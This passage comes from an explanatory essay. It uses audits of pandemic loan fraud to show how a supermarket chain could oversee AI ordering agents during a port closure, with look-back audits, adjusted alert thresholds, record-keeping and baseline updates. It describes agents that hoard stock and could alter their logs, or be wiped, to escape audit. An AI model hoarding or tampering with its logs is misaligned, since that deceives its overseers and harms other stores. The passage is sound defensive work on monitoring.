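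In 2023 the SBA's inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion from the two programmes, or at least 17% of the money, was potentially fraudulent. MeriTalk's *SBA OIG Potentially Fraudulent COVID Loans Topped $200B* divides this into more than $136 billion of disaster loans and $64 billion of Paycheck Protection loans. The SBA's own estimate that year was about $36 billion. The inspector general counted loans with warning signs, while the SBA counted those it still considered likely to be fraudulent after further review. The gap resembles that between alerts and confirmed cases, although neither estimate is a count of proven fraud. If the SBA is right, less than a fifth of the suspicious money went to fraud, but the agency approved the loans and so has an interest in a low figure.

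There was a good case for speed, because a business that can't pay its staff in April gets little help from a loan that arrives in September. The online lenders that later attracted the most suspicion also served people whom banks had neglected. Future Nexus, an industry advocacy site, cites research by Erel and Liebersohn showing that these companies lent more in areas with few bank branches and low incomes. It also cites Federal Reserve figures showing that large banks made over 90% of their loans under the programme to existing customers, compared with 30% for online lenders. Stricter checks would probably have delayed loans to many of the new customers.

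But speed doesn't explain all of the suspicious lending. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan's *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023) looked for warning signs such as unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, and implausibly high pay per employee. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that 12% of all loans had at least one sign, compared with 23% of those from online lenders. All lenders worked under the same rules in the same emergency, so the difference must come from the lenders or the borrowers they attracted. Dishonest borrowers may well have sought out the lenders that checked least.

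The problem also grew as the emergency went on. According to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*, an early version of the study found warning signs in about 10% of online lenders' loans at the start and in more than 40% by the end. The published version also finds a fourfold rise by 2021. The argument for paying first and checking later was strongest in the first weeks, when there was no time to build better checks, but much weaker a year later. An end date would have forced someone to justify the policy again.

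Lenders had little reason to become stricter on their own. They earned $36.2 billion in fees, as CFO Dive reports, and the government bore the loss if a loan went bad. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* therefore puts much of the blame on the programme's rules. A store manager has a similar incentive if they earn a bonus for full shelves while other stores bear the shortage.

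Later checks found many suspicious cases but recovered much less. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that the SBA referred over 669,000 potentially fraudulent loans to its inspector general. At 1,000 cases a month, investigators would need almost 56 years to close them all. The SBA's reviews also helped it refuse to write off $4.7 billion of Paycheck Protection loans, about 7% of the inspector general's estimate of potential fraud in that programme. Borrowers may never repay that money.

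### When a look-back audit can replace checks during the shock

After the shock, a *look-back audit* checks what an agent did during it. Britain's financial regulator suggested similar reviews to firms in 2020.

Such audits can deter hoarding well under the right conditions. Suppose the monitor keeps doing 20 audits a day for 30 days after the port reopens, and uses 15 of them to check what the oil buyers did during the closure. It can check 450 of the 500 without auditing any store twice. Unlike a rotation of live audits, this gives no store a safe period, because a store can't change what it did last month. A store that starts hoarding on the last day of the closure faces the same risk as one that started on the first. If each audit finds 80% of hoards, hoarding costs a store £720 on average (0.9 × 0.8 × £1,000), well above the £400 it gains.

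Four conditions have to hold before a monitor can rely on this.

**The records are complete, and nobody can alter them.** The environmental policy did not meet this condition, because a company that skips a smokestack test leaves no result to audit. AI agents are easier to audit in one respect, since every order passes through software that can log it. But an agent with access to the logs might change them, and a log shows only the stock an agent reported, which may differ from what was in the storeroom. Stock counts and delivery scans therefore have to continue during a shock, even if the monitor postpones reading them. Auditors also need access to records held by others. GAO, for example, could compare pandemic borrowers with a national database of new hires that the SBA was not able to use.

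**Someone can reverse the harm.** A chain can move hoarded oil to other stores, or compensate those stores if the hoarder has sold it. But it can't undo a leak of customers' data, and it would have to pay to cancel a binding three-year contract. Actions that could leak data or commit the chain to such a contract still need a person's approval during the shock, even if the later audit will be thorough.

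**Someone can still be held to account.** In the loan programme, some borrowers were businesses that barely existed. An AI agent can disappear even more easily, because its owner may replace its model, wipe its memory or retire it before the audit starts. If the chain can hold only half of the hoarders to account, the average loss in the example falls from £720 to £360, and hoarding becomes profitable again. The penalty should therefore fall on the owner and still apply if the agent changes. The chain could also withhold part of a store's bonus until the look-back audit is complete.

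Copying and retraining also affect what an audit can prove. If a chain copied a hoarding agent's settings to 30 other stores, one confirmed case is a reason to check all 30, provided the logs record where each store's settings came from. If the developer has retrained the model since the shock, tests of the new version reveal little about the old one. The chain should therefore save the model version, instructions and memory that each agent used. If an outside company controls the model and may withdraw it, the chain should at least record which version each agent used.

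**The owners know about the audit beforehand.** Announcing an audit means it can deter hoarding as well as find it. The environmental agency mostly announced the opposite, telling companies that it didn't expect to fine them or ask for much of the missing monitoring. The supermarket chain should tell owners, on the day it relaxes the threshold, that it will check the whole period later. Nobody seems to have tested whether the prospect of a later audit restrains AI agents themselves.

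A chain could meet all four conditions for ordinary oil orders, so it could reasonably relax the threshold during the closure and check afterwards. It couldn't meet them all for an agent that can send the region's reserve stock to an outside buyer.

### Choosing what to look back at

Besides the agents' activity, the logs should record which settings applied on each day, which alerts nobody read, and which stores a manager excused. Someone other than the operator who relaxed the settings should lead the audit, because part of its purpose is to judge that decision.

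Auditors can then concentrate on the cases that the higher threshold let through. In the constructed example, these are the agents that scored between 2.8 and 5.2 during the shock. On an average day they include about 760 honest agents and nine defectors, or one defector in 85. Among agents that scored below 2.8, only about one in 1,700 is defecting. Auditors should therefore take a much larger sample from the relaxed period than from an ordinary month, and draw most of it from that middle band. But five or six of the 20 defectors score below 2.8 on any given day, so some of the sample should come from there too. Auditors can check the results against the random audits done during the shock. If the look-back audit finds far less hoarding than those did, it has probably missed some.

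Averaging 30 days of scores has limited benefit because honest adaptation can also last all month. If three-quarters of the variance in honest scores comes from lasting differences, such as distance from the port, the average has a spread of 1.7, compared with 0.37 if the scores varied independently from day to day. At the same false-alarm rate as the calm threshold of 3, the monitor would catch about five defectors, compared with three from a single day's scores. Looking back helps mainly because more facts are available. Auditors can see how much oil arrived, how much each store sold, and whether the supplier that an agent claimed had failed really did.

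They should also compare each store's behaviour before, during and after the closure. The table shows average daily orders of oil, in cases, for four imaginary stores.

| Store | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, returns to normal | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Honest, has gained customers | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| Hoarder that continues | 100 | 190 | 190 |
| Hoarder that sells off its hoard | 100 | 190 | 60 |

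The last store would look harmless to a monitor that watches only for large orders. It bought 40 extra cases a day for 30 days, so it can order 40 fewer a day than usual for the next 30. An honest store that built up a reserve in case the closure lasted longer would show much the same pattern. Auditors can tell the two apart by checking whether the store reported its extra stock to the sharing arrangement.

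For the chain as a whole, auditors can use the method Persico and Johnson used for counties. Suppose missing stock rises from 1% to 6% of deliveries among the oil buyers, and from 1% to 2% among similar stores that the closure didn't affect. The extra rise is four percentage points. Some of that may have an innocent explanation, for example if staff in the worst-hit stores were too busy to record damaged goods.

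This comparison can't separate the effects of the closure and the relaxed threshold if both began on the same day, as they nearly did in March 2020. The chain could separate them by relaxing the threshold, and later restoring it, a few days earlier in some randomly chosen regions than in others. If hoarding rises in each region soon after its own threshold changes, the threshold is probably responsible.

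### Keeping the shock out of the new baseline

Until the audit is complete, the monitor should exclude the whole emergency period from its moving baseline, because including it would make a month of hoarding look normal. Meanwhile, it can use the copy of the baseline it saved when the port closed. That copy will cause some false alarms about stores that have kept their new suppliers, but reviewers can handle those now that the queue is short.

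As the audit proceeds, the monitor can update its baseline with periods that auditors have cleared, but it should exclude confirmed hoards. It should draw the cleared periods from a random sample of stores, not just from those that looked ordinary. Otherwise the new baseline will be too narrow, and the monitor will flag honest stores that adapted in unusual ways.

The cleared records from the closure are also worth keeping as a separate baseline for the next closure. They show how much honest orders vary when a port closes, which the monitor had to guess the first time. The confirmed cases of hoarding give the monitor a better starting estimate of how many agents hoard.
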